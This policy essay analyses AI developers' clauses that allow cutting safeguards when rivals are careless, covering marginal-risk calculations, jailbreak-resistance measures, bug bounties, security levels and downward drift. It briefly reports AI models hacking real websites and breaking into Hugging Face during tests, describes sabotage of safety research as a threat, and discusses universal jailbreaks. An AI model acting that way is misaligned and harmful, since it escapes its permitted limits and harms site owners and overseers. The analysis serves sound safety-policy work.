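Some attackers probably compare models and others don't. Suppose half pick the weakest model and the rest split evenly between the two. The risk is half the harm rate of the weaker model, plus a quarter of ours, plus a quarter of the rival's. With our safeguards at 80 and the rival's at 40, the risk is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.50. It rises to 0.59 if we drop to 45, and to 0.90 if we drop to 0, because the attackers who look for the weakest model would then use ours.

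The table gives the risk, rounded to two decimal places, for different shares of attackers who pick the weakest model. The rival stays at 40 throughout.

| Our level | No attackers pick the weakest | Half do | 90% do | All do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 45 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A developer that drops to 45 satisfies a stay-above rule with a margin of 5, yet in the mixed case it raises the risk by more than a sixth. Following a stay-above rule therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer meets OpenAI's other condition, that the cut must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That condition can be much stricter than the stay-above rule. If OpenAI treated a rise of 0.01 as the most it could ignore, it could drop only from 80 to 76. If 90% of attackers picked the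 weakest model, the same limit would let it drop to 60.

How much a rise of a sixth matters depends on the size of the danger. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives 1 in 50 per decade as a high-end estimate of the chance of a catastrophe caused by novel biological or chemical weapons. If every such attack relied on one of the two models, a cut from 80 to 45 would raise that chance from 2% to about 2.35% per decade. Anthropic also estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 amounts to hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. At that rate, the cut would add at least several billion dollars a year in expected damage. Mowshowitz thinks 1 in 50 is too low for a high-end estimate, which would make the added damage greater.

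Nobody seems to know what share of attackers compare models. A group that plans for months has time to test several, while someone acting on impulse probably uses whatever is on their phone. The most dangerous attackers are therefore likely to be the ones who switch to a rival's model. That strengthens the case for matching the rival's safeguards, but those attackers also have the most to gain from a better model.

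### The rival's model has to be as useful

Attackers care about a model's capabilities as well as its safeguards. OpenAI's clause requires the rival's model to reach the High or Critical threshold, but two models that reach High can differ greatly in how much they help attackers.

Suppose the rival's model gives an attacker half as much help as ours. With the rival's safeguards at 40, its harm rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Attackers who want the best chance of success will prefer it to ours only while our harm rate is below 0.30, which requires safeguards above 70. If we matched the rival's safeguards at 40, our harm rate would be 0.60, doubling the risk from these attackers. Staying 5 points above the rival hardly helps, since our harm rate at 45 is 0.55.

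A developer with a clear lead in capability has the weakest case for lowering its safeguards, because attackers can't get an equally capable model elsewhere. A rule that compares only safeguards doesn't account for this lead.

### Compared with what?

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. In its February report, Anthropic describes the marginal risk of its systems as the risk they impose "over and above" the risks from other developers' systems. This suggests a comparison with a world without Anthropic's models.

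In the mixed case, if our model didn't exist, every attacker would use the rival's and the risk would be 0.60. With our safeguards at 80, the risk is 0.50, because some attackers try our model and fail. With our safeguards at 45, it is 0.59, which is still below 0.60. We could therefore cut our safeguards from 80 to 45 and truthfully say that our model adds nothing to the risk from the rival's, even though the cut would raise the risk by 0.09.

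This result assumes that the attackers who fail with our model would otherwise have used the rival's, though some would have given up. It still shows why OpenAI's condition is the better test. OpenAI asks whether the cut increases the risk, so the natural baseline is the developer's own safeguards before the cut.

Anthropic also reports the absolute risk, which it defines as the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like its own. The same cut looks far worse on that measure, since the risk would rise from 0.20 with every developer at 80 to 0.55 with every developer at 45.

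### Which risks can move to a rival's model

Misuse shifts most easily from one company's model to another's, because someone who meets a refusal can try a different model within minutes. Harm from a model's own actions mostly can't shift this way. Anthropic gives the example of sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions, perhaps by altering the results of safety research. Such a model acts where it has access, so a rival's failure to monitor its models doesn't reduce the opportunities for sabotage by a developer's own models.

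After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own records. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found 141,006 cases in an evaluation in which its AI had unintended access to the internet, and in three incidents the AI had hacked real websites. OpenAI's accident added to Anthropic's, and the public had to bear both.

When a single catastrophe would end everything, a rival's carelessness reduces the value of our safeguards, but only slightly. Suppose a rival's model has a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe in a given year, and cutting our monitoring raises our own model's chance from 1% to 5%. If the two risks are independent, the combined chance rises from 10.9% to 14.5%, or 3.6 points. With a perfectly safe rival, it would rise 4 points. Our monitoring would be nearly worthless only if the rival's model were almost certain to cause a catastrophe by itself.

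Theft is a partial exception. Thieves might take a rival's weights instead of ours if the rival guards them badly. But a well-funded thief can steal both, and will want the more capable model most. A stolen copy also has no filters, so it is a new model at level 0. If every attacker looks for the weakest model, the theft of our weights raises the risk from 0.60 to 1.00, even though our service is still at 80 and the rival's at 40. A thief gains little by stealing our weights only if a rival publishes those of an equally capable model.

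If another company trains its own model on our model's outputs without permission, the copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Mowshowitz discusses this practice under Anthropic's term, "distillation attack". Measures that make distillation harder are therefore still useful when a rival is careless, at least while our model is more capable than the rival's.

Karnofsky doubts that protecting weights against the strongest state attackers is worth it, because the measures would be extreme and a company developing quickly couldn't tolerate them. These are reasons to expect less of every developer, whatever its rivals do.

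The marginal-risk argument can therefore apply to filters that block dangerous requests, identity checks on customers, and limits on who may use a model for sensitive work. It can't apply to the monitoring of a developer's own AI agents, the isolation of its test environments or, in most cases, the security of its weights. Neither company's clause made this distinction. Anthropic's footnote covered all of its required safeguards, including security. OpenAI's clause covers the safeguards in one capability area, so only its condition about overall risk would stop OpenAI from loosening security because a rival has poor filters. A clause that listed the safeguards it applied to would be safer.

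### The critics' case

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, responded to OpenAI's clause by saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (quoted in Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). He accused the companies of openly racing to build AI systems smarter than humans while admitting how dangerous this is. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the companies' decisions.

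Neither man addresses the claim that a cut might add no harm, and OpenAI could reply that its clause forbids cuts that meaningfully raise the risk. But Tegmark's objection does show a gap in the calculations above, which all hold the rival at 40. If our cut prompted other developers to cut their safeguards too, the marginal harm would have to include the harm from their cuts, which a developer that assesses only its own model would leave out.

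Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's argument has no natural limit. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he predicts that pointing to worse companies will become a nearly universal excuse to go ahead, however great the risk, whenever stopping would be costly. He promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause. He also thinks the policy change will make other companies less willing to bear costs for safety.

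He contrasts this with the old footnote, which relied on Anthropic itself adding little risk. On his reading, Anthropic is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold first, even if the added risk isn't small. A developer that gets there first can't use the marginal-risk argument, because attackers have no equally dangerous model to use instead, so it can only use the argument about influence.

Anthropic's disclosure and approval rules for marginal-risk arguments address part of this. Mowshowitz has also softened somewhat. He was sceptical of such reports before reading Anthropic's August report, but came away thinking that Anthropic had disclosed many things, some of them embarrassing, that it could have kept to itself. Karnofsky argues that the message sent to other companies is true. He thinks companies were not going to slow down alone, and that regulators who understand this may conclude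 that they can't leave safety to the companies.

Another objection, which Mowshowitz credits to Drake Thomas, is that a decent actor doesn't impose a serious risk of extinction on the planet, whatever others are doing. This moral objection has some force even if total harm stays the same, because a developer that matches a careless rival will help some attackers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and it will be responsible for what they do. That won't persuade anyone who judges a cut only by total harm. A stay-above rule meets the objection better than exact matching, because attackers who want the model with the weakest safeguards will still go to the rival.

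### Is influence worth a cut?

Supporters of the new policy disagree about whether to keep racing. The researcher davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that voluntary slowdowns can no longer plausibly lead to an international agreement, so racing now gives most living people the best odds. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, also thinks that Anthropic was right to drop an unworkable policy, but he wants the company to stop building more capable models and campaign for a pause.

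The case for influence is that a leading company can shape both research and law. Karnofsky thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He also observes that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do than something no company has tried. Some evidence for this is that California now requires developers to publish the kind of framework that Anthropic wrote first.

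But this second observation is a reason to keep safeguards in place. If law follows practice, a developer that weakens its filters to match a rival's removes an example regulators could have copied. Influence may be a good reason not to pause, or not to attempt security that would take years to build, but it is a poor reason to weaken a safeguard that already works, unless keeping it is so expensive that the developer can't stay near the front.

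A leading company also speeds up its rivals. Mowshowitz says that rivals distil Anthropic's models and use Claude in their own development, that Anthropic's research spreads, and that its commercial success attracts investment. He grants that the company's support for safety laws and its openness about risk count in its favour, but says it obviously can't judge the balance objectively.

The mixed case shows roughly how large the benefits would have to be. Suppose each point we cut from our safeguards gains us some influence, which we can measure in the same units as the risk. While we are above the rival, each point we cut adds 0.0025 to the risk. Once we are below it, each point adds 0.0075, because we also attract the attackers who look for the weakest model.

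If giving up a point of safeguards gains us less than 0.0025, we should stay at 80. If it gains us between 0.0025 and 0.0075, we should drop to 40, the rival's level, and no further. We should go all the way to 0 only if each point gains us more than 0.0075. But each point we give up below the rival's level loses us 0.0075 wherever that level is, so a benefit that large would justify giving up our safeguards even if the rival were at 80, and the rival's carelessness would not affect the decision.

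## How can one developer's safeguards be compared with another's?

Outside testers can roughly compare how well two released models resist misuse, but they can say very little about how well two companies secure their model weights or monitor their own models. A developer that claims to be more protective than a rival can therefore support only part of that claim.

The calculations so far assumed that we knew the rival was at 40. Without a measurement, "comparable" and "more protective" hardly restrict a developer, because it could claim the rival was at 40 or at 60 and nobody could show that it was wrong. With a margin of 5, the first claim would let it cut its own safeguards to 45, and the second only to 65.

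### Measures, performance and remaining risk

Measures are the easiest thing to compare, such as whether the rival has a classifier or pays people who report flaws. This information is often on the rival's website. But classifiers vary a lot in quality, so two companies with identical lists of measures may give very different protection.

Comparing performance means comparing how much effort it takes to defeat each developer's safeguards. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "protective", and it allows for companies that reach the same protection by different means.

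Comparing remaining risk means estimating how much harm is still likely, given what each model can do and who has access to it. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic expanded a programme in October 2026 that gives vetted cybersecurity professionals its strongest models with fewer safeguards. It reserves the least restricted of three tiers for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids, and vets each of them together with the US government. A tester inside that tier would find weak filters, but the risk is probably still lower than if the public had the same version, because few attackers could get in.

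Remaining risk is roughly the number of attackers with access, times the chance that each gets past the safeguards, times how much the model then helps them. In an invented example, two developers' models are each available to 1,000 would-be attackers. One developer's safeguards stop 98% of them, and its model gives the rest full help, so the remaining risk is 1,000 × 0.02 × 1 = 20. Its rival's safeguards stop only 95%, but the rival's model gives 30% as much help, so the remaining risk is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 15. The rival's product is safer despite its weaker safeguards, but a developer that wanted to justify relaxing its own safeguards could mention only the rival's safeguards.

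In cybersecurity, even the filters are hard to compare. Anthropic points out that professional security testers do much of what attackers do, and that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It expects to block requests for this kind of work on its Fable 5 model until it can better limit access to people it can trust. A rival that allows the same requests after checking users' identities has a filter that looks weaker, but its model is not necessarily more dangerous.

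### Hours of expert effort

The best public evidence on how well safeguards perform comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. Its testers pose as attackers and record how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a range of forbidden requests.

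The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's biological safeguards and more than 7 hours to get past the later one's, about 40 times as long. The testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tried, so no developer's safeguards are fully effective.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same team's work, Davies (2025) compared the latest models from different companies. Some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Models on sale at the same time therefore differed roughly tenfold, so the careless rival described in the developers' clauses is realistic.

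Davies also described a larger gap within a single model, which took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. If we compared our biology filters with a rival's filters for something else, we could find a thirtyfold difference in the time needed to break them, even if the two products were identical.

The most recent figure seems to be for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Six hours for cyber requests is not evidence that safeguards have weakened since the seven-hour result for biological requests, because the two figures cover different kinds of request.

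Davies calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric". One difficulty is that hours don't translate into a safeguard level at a fixed rate. Suppose 90% of attackers give up within an hour and the rest are willing to work for weeks. Raising the time to attack from 10 minutes to 7 hours would stop nine attackers out of ten, but raising it again from 7 hours to 70 would stop almost nobody else.

The result also depends on how much help the testers get. Anthropic gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which let them refine their attacks. That is good practice, but it presumably shortens the time they need to break the safeguards, so a rival that gives testers only the public product may appear to have stronger safeguards than it does.

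Testers also improve over time. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress. If the team became twice as fast in a year, a model that takes them five hours to break now would have taken ten a year ago. A fair comparison therefore needs the same team to test both models at about the same time, with the same access.

An attack that succeeds in a test may also matter little in practice. The institute warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answer is accurate or usable by a novice. Bengio and colleagues add that developers release models so quickly that safeguards are difficult to evaluate under realistic conditions.

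The main obstacle to a matching rule is that the UK AI Security Institute doesn't name the systems behind its figures and says it doesn't intend to compare particular developers. OpenAI therefore couldn't use the published figures to confirm that a given rival's safeguards fall short. It couldn't infer this from the rival's capabilities either, because in data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute thinks most of the difference comes from the effort companies put into their defences.

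### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find flaws. In Anthropic's first bounty for its classifiers, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get one model to answer ten forbidden questions. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that worked for all ten. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that a later public challenge, on a newer version, drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams won, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

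Anthropic's researchers later tested a newer system for more than 1,700 hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The government testers' seven hours measure how long one successful attack took, while the 1,700 hours are the total for many attempts that failed a demanding test, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic's filter is hundreds of times stronger. An attack that got detailed answers to six of the eight questions would count as a failure, although it might be very useful to an attacker.

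The same paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or one request in 2,000. A comparison of filters should include refusal rates as well as resistance to attack, since a filter that refused everything would resist attacks best. A developer whose filter refuses so few requests can hardly claim that a careless rival forces it to switch the filter off.

*Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of finished or changed safety goals, describes an October 2026 test of how much a bounty misses. Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared it with the bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September, using eight questions for each of three generations of biological weapons classifiers. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

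The best entry to a bounty is not the best possible attack, and a bounty with no successful entries is weak evidence that a filter is strong. People may also not enter because the prize is small, or they may keep a working technique to themselves. If we judge our own filters with an automated attacker and a rival's by its bounty results, we will find more flaws in ours, and the rival's will look stronger than they are.

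An automated attacker could in principle give every developer the same test, which would remove some of the problems with human testers. But Anthropic judged this contest itself and has not yet published the fuller account it promised. It also built the system to attack its own classifiers, so the system might do worse against a rival's filters simply because it wasn't designed for them.

Developers also lack a common way to grade the flaws they find. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working on a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how broad that gain is, how easily an attacker could turn it into a weapon, and how easy it is to discover. Such ratings would help distinguish a developer with one catastrophic flaw from a developer with ten trivial ones.

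### Security levels

The usual scale for comparing protection against weight theft comes from the RAND report that Anthropic cited when it rewrote its policy. It has five security levels, each defined by the attackers a company could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professional hackers who attack opportunistically, and level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers the routine operations of leading state agencies, and level 5 covers those agencies' top priorities.

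RAND also gives rough budgets for these attackers, which show how uneven the steps between levels are. At level 2, the attacker is one person with several weeks and up to $10,000. At level 4, it is about 100 people with a year and up to $10 million. A company can still promise to stay one level above its rival, which is a clear rule, but it makes no sense to average security levels or call level 4 twice as secure as level 2.

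The scale's weakness is that outsiders can't place a company on it. No leading developer appears to have published an independent rating, and a successful thief has every reason to keep quiet. Anthropic (2026) writes in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that security is fundamentally about "the strength of the weakest link". A long list of good security measures is therefore little evidence of a company's level, because the list won't include the weaknesses the company has overlooked.

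Counts of known flaws are hard to interpret too. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 security flaws inside the company. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that AI tools were finding flaws on a similar scale across the industry. If he is right, a rival that reports only 100 has probably searched less.

### Company reports, mutual tests and scorecards

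Developers' own reports are the main source on what outsiders can't test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its models internally, with sections on evaluating that monitoring, protecting weights, isolating test environments, and the limitations of these measures. Another Anthropic report, on misuse safeguards, lists classifiers, manual vetting of the users who may bypass them, a bug bounty, and contractors who watch forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks.

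Readers can use such reports to compare developers' safeguards, but it is harder to compare how well those safeguards work. Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", and a rival that knows less than Anthropic does can't be more precise. Anthropic also removes some details from public documents to avoid helping attackers. Its full-time employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust get the complete version of the roadmap.

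OpenAI and Anthropic made a more direct comparison in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some of the filters around the models so that the tests could run. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models followed the order of priority among instructions well, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse.

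So the ranking depended on which models and tests the companies chose. A developer also knows its own tests better than its rival does and may have trained its models on similar ones. With some filters relaxed, the companies were largely comparing the models themselves, whereas customers and attackers encounter the models with filters on. Still, the exercise shows that two competitors can give each other enough access for a real comparison when both want one.

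Scorecards rate what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice for each criterion among the 12 would have scored 54%.

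Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not do what its written commitments say, and that they checked only whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The scores are also dated, since Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. California law makes the commitments slightly better evidence of conduct, because a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. But a developer that cited these scores to show that a rival's safeguards were four times weaker would only be comparing written commitments.

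The table shows which safeguards each yardstick covers.

| Yardstick | What it compares | Misuse | Theft | Harmful action by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert effort | Performance | Yes | No | No |
| Bug bounties for jailbreaks | Performance | Yes | No | No |
| RAND levels | Performance, if somebody could inspect the company | No | Yes | No |
| Company reports | Measures, and the company's own view of remaining risk | Partly | Partly | Partly |
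| OpenAI and Anthropic's mutual tests | Performance of models with some filters relaxed | Partly | No | Partly |
| Scorecards | Written commitments | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Methods for comparing safeguards are weakest for those against theft and against a model's own actions, where a rival's carelessness rarely justifies weakening one's own protections. This weakness would matter a great deal under a clause that let a developer relax all its safeguards at once.

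### The European test for "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a more exact test for comparing two models. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the final text of July 2025, a signatory is exempt from some duties, such as bringing in independent outside evaluators, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The test covers one risk at a time, so a model might pass for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

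The reference model must pose an acceptable risk, so a careless rival's model doesn't qualify. This prevents a developer from using the test to justify weakening its safeguards to match that rival's.

The signatory must also have enough visibility into the reference model's architecture, its capabilities and tendencies, the tools and access it has in use, and its safety measures. The Code assumes that signatories have this visibility into their own models. For other models, the signatory needs all the information necessary to assess these things, including the weights. Few developers would know that much about a competitor's closed model, so signatories will mostly compare a new model with one of their own, or perhaps with one whose weights are public.

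To pass, the new model must not create materially different routes to harm, and it must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. The signatory must also know of no other difference that is likely to raise the risk. If the signatory is uncertain, for example because it lacks information about the reference model, it must leave a wide enough safety margin.

OpenAI's clause would be much stronger with that last requirement. If we estimate the rival's level as *r* and could be wrong by as much as *e* points, we could be sure of staying above the rival by a margin *m* only if we cut no lower than *r + e + m*. If our present level is already at or below that, we couldn't cut at all. Starting from 80, with an estimate of 40, a possible error of 10 and a margin of 5, we could cut to 55. With a possible error of 35, we would have to stay at 80.

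Under this rule, a developer that knows little about its rival must keep its safeguards and can cut them further only as it learns more. The drawback is that a careless rival could block even a justified cut by being secretive. That seems acceptable, since the careful developer loses some money or speed while the public keeps its protection.

### Adding up strengths and weaknesses

Even perfect measurements wouldn't settle which developer is more protective, because each may be better in one respect and worse in another. Suppose we score 80 on misuse and 60 on security against theft, while the rival scores 50 and 95. The table shows how far we could cut our safeguards, with no margin, under three ways of combining the scores.

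| Rule | Our score against the rival's | Lowest permitted levels (misuse, security) |
|---|---|---|
| Total score, both categories weighted equally | 70 against 72.5 | 80, 60 (no cut) |
| Category by category | 80 against 50 on misuse, 60 against 95 on security | 50, 60 |
| Weakest category | 60 against 50 | 50, 50 |

If we compare total scores, the rival is slightly more protective, so we can't cut anything. If we compare each category separately, we can cut our misuse filters to 50 but have to keep our security as it is. If we judge each company by its weakest category, the rival's 50 is below our 60, so we can cut both our misuse filters and our security.

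The total score depends on the weights, and a developer that wants to cut safeguards will choose weights that favor it. If misuse counts for more than about 54% of the total, we score higher than the rival. At 60%, for instance, we score 72 against 68 and may cut. The cuts need not be in areas where the rival is weak, so we could lower our security score from 60 to 50, although the rival's is 95.

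A weakest-category rule makes sense for describing a single company, since a thief who copies the weights doesn't have to get past any filters. It works badly for deciding when we may relax our own safeguards. In this example, it lets us weaken our security because the rival has poor filters, even though those filters don't affect the risk that our weights are stolen.

The category-by-category rule fits the marginal-risk argument best, because it lets a developer relax safeguards only where attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But when there are several rivals, it can leave the developer less protective overall than any of them. Suppose one rival scores 50 on misuse and 95 on security, and another scores 95 on misuse and 50 on security. A developer that matches the lowest score in each category can drop to 50 on both. It can avoid this by matching one named rival in every category.

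OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above a rival's seems to refer to a single overall level, so even within biology OpenAI would have to weigh filters against security. Trade arbitrators face an easier comparison because they can usually express both sides of a dispute in money.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

Outsiders can see how a released model answers, whether a company runs a bounty and what it publishes. They mostly can't see how the company uses unreleased models, whether anybody monitors those models, who has exemptions from the filters or how well the company guards the weights.

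Anthropic's own disclosures show that outsiders can miss large gaps in a developer's safeguards. For eleven months, Anthropic left filters off for its contractors, and nobody testing the public product could have detected this. The Next Web reports that the contractors generated about 133 million exchanges and that the setting that disabled blocking also disabled logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a fairly unskilled attacker. A rival that compared itself with Anthropic's published safeguards during that time would have credited Anthropic with filters that weren't running on this traffic.

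The incidents in which Claude models broke into real websites during tests are similar. Anthropic traced the earliest to April 2026 and published its findings at the end of July, after its own review. The models had safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally adds for public use. An outside tester would have been examining a system with different protections.

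In both cases, the public learned of the problem because the developer looked for it and disclosed it. Competitor-conditional clauses give developers a reason not to do this. OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards fall short, and the strongest confirmation it could get is the rival's own admission. A developer that publishes its failures is therefore easier to cite as careless than one that never checks its contractor traffic.

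Outside experts can judge a developer better when they have private access. METR read the private version of Anthropic's August report and was able to question the method behind it, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But METR was judging one company, and to compare two, the same experts would need similar access to both.

Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would see more of its models and internal information than outside testers usually do. In October 2026, it also promised to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such access, including who pays the evaluators and how they stay independent. According to Mathur, Amodei wants a law that gives embedded evaluators access like an employee's. Evaluators placed at several companies could report that one guards its weights better than another without publishing details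 that would help a thief. Until several developers accept embedded evaluators, comparisons of security and internal monitoring will rest on what companies say about themselves.

### Why companies might misstate the comparison

A rival already has reason to overstate its safeguards, to reassure customers and regulators. A stay-above rule gives it another. If the rival is at 40 but convinces us that it is at 70, a margin of 5 puts our minimum at 75 instead of 45, so we keep bearing the burden of safeguards that the rival doesn't have.

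This lie could make the public safer. In the mixed case, where half of all attackers look for the weakest model, the risk is about 0.51 with our safeguards at 75 and 0.59 with them at 45. But customers and regulators who believe the lie will put less pressure on the rival to improve.

A developer that wants permission to cut its safeguards has the opposite motive, to understate the rival's, and acting on it would do more harm. Suppose the rival is really at 60 and we claim it is at 30. An honest estimate would let us cut to 65, leaving the risk at about 0.39. The false one would let us cut to 35, raising the risk to about 0.59, roughly 50% higher.

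We could make a rival's safeguards look weaker than ours without reporting anything false. We could test the rival's model on the requests it handles worst and our own on biological misuse, then report 10 minutes for theirs and five hours for ours. We could also quote an old result from before the rival fixed a flaw, or choose weights that favour our strengths. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure risk relative to competitors could collectively weaken their standards over time, and habitually underrating rivals' safeguards would speed that up.

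A company may also have good reason to say little about strong safeguards, because details help attackers. A rival's silence or refusal to answer questions is therefore poor evidence of carelessness.

One remedy is to have a neutral tester make the comparison instead of the developer that profits from it. Before any safeguards are cut, the tester could run the same tests on both products, in the same categories and the same month, and let the rival correct mistakes. A rival with strong safeguards would have a reason to cooperate, since a good result would remove the developer's excuse to cut its own. The UK AI Security Institute already tests models from several leading companies and could probably do this for misuse filters now, if the companies agreed to be named.

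## Does matching pull every developer down to the least careful one?

If developers measure one another's safeguards accurately, proportional matching and stay-above rules can lower careful developers' safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer's, but not below it. If they habitually underrate one another, two careful developers can lead each other to keep weakening their safeguards, even without a careless rival. In 2025 and 2026, developers publicly raised their safeguards more often than they lowered them, but nobody can tell how much of this was a response to rivals.

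### A careless third developer

Suppose developers A and B keep their safeguards at 80, and each has a stay-above rule with a margin of 5. A third developer, C, has no clause and keeps its safeguards at 40. A can cite C and drop to 45. B can then also drop to 45 if it cites C, but only to 50 if it cites A.

B might have to cite A instead of C if C's model is much less capable than its own, since attackers would get less help from C's model. C's carelessness would still weaken B's safeguards through A, though each step adds the margin. A developer that cited B could drop to 55, and one that cited that developer could drop to 60.

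The table shows how far the three developers' safeguards can fall under each rule. The risk figures assume the same kind of mix of attackers as before, in which half pick the weakest model and the rest split evenly among all three.

| Rule | A | B | C | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cuts | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0.467 |
| Stay-above, B cites A | 45 | 50 | 40 | 0.575 |
| Stay-above, B cites C | 45 | 45 | 40 | 0.583 |
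| Proportional matching | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.600 |
| Wholesale relaxation | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.933 |

The stay-above rule limits how far A and B cut their safeguards, but they still go from 40 points more protective than C to only 5 or 10 points more. Attackers who look for the weakest model use C's both before and after the cuts, so all of the added risk comes from attackers who don't compare models.

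Under wholesale relaxation, A and B may end up with weaker safeguards than C. C is then the most careful of the three without having improved anything, and attackers who were using its model have a reason to switch. If C later adopted a clause of its own, it could cite A and B and relax its safeguards too. C couldn't do this under a stay-above rule, because A and B would always need stronger safeguards than C's.

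Under a stay-above rule, one careless company can still lower the safeguards of all three. If C cuts its safeguards from 40 to 20, A and B may lower theirs to 25.

Without C, A and B both stay at 80. Neither can go lower, because each would have to stay at least 5 points above the other. Two careful developers can't start a race to the bottom under this rule as long as both follow it and measure correctly.

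### Two careful developers who underrate each other

The difficult part is measuring the other developer's level correctly. Suppose there is no C, and A and B start at 80 with a margin of 2, but each understates the other's level by 5. A believes B is at 75, so it drops to 77. B then believes A is at 72, so it drops to 74. They keep taking turns, each dropping to 3 below the other's actual level.

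| Move | Developer that cuts | Rival's true level | Its estimate of the rival | Its new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80 | 75 | 77 |
| 2 | B | 77 | 72 | 74 |
| 3 | A | 74 | 69 | 71 |
| 4 | B | 71 | 66 | 68 |
| 10 | B | 53 | 48 | 50 |

After ten moves the level is 50. Neither developer was careless at the start, and each believes that it is the more protective of the two and has kept its promise at every step. If each reviews its safeguards twice a year, the fall takes two and a half years.

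In general, a developer that understates its rival's true level *r* by *u* and keeps a margin of *m* can drop to *r* − *u* + *m*. If *u* is larger than *m*, this is below the rival's level, and the rival can then do the same. The drift stops only if *m* is at least as large as *u*. A margin of 5 would have kept both developers at 80.

An honest developer gets pulled down too. Suppose A measures B perfectly and only B understates its rival by 5. B drops to 77, A may drop to 79, B drops to 76, and A may drop to 78. Each pair of moves now lowers both developers by only one point, but the fall continues. To prevent it when the two errors differ, their average must be no larger than the margin.

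Unbiased errors also cause downward drift if developers may cut safeguards but have no duty to restore them. Suppose each new estimate of the rival's safeguards is equally likely to be 5 points too low or 5 points too high. Low estimates permit cuts but high ones don't require increases, so the errors don't cancel out. The lower of the two developers' safeguard levels then falls by about one point per move in the long run, a third as fast as when both always underrate each other.

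OpenAI's other condition, that a cut must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, might not stop the drift either. With the same mix of attackers and only two developers, the first cut adds about 0.02 to the risk and each later one adds 0.03. An assessor who ignored rises of up to 0.03 and compared the risk after each cut only with the risk just before it would approve all ten cuts, which together raise the risk from 0.20 to 0.49.

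The drift also means that a rule to stay above C no longer guarantees staying above it. If A understates C's level by 5, it puts C at 35 and drops to 37, below C's true level of 40. B can then cite A and go even lower.

A stricter trigger could stop this. After the first move, the developer whose turn it is always sees a gap of 8 points between its own level and its estimate of the rival's, so a clause requiring a gap of at least 10 would never allow a cut. A fixed minimum that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate also works. Having both developers rely on the same neutral tester could also stop it, because neither would be acting on its own biased estimate.

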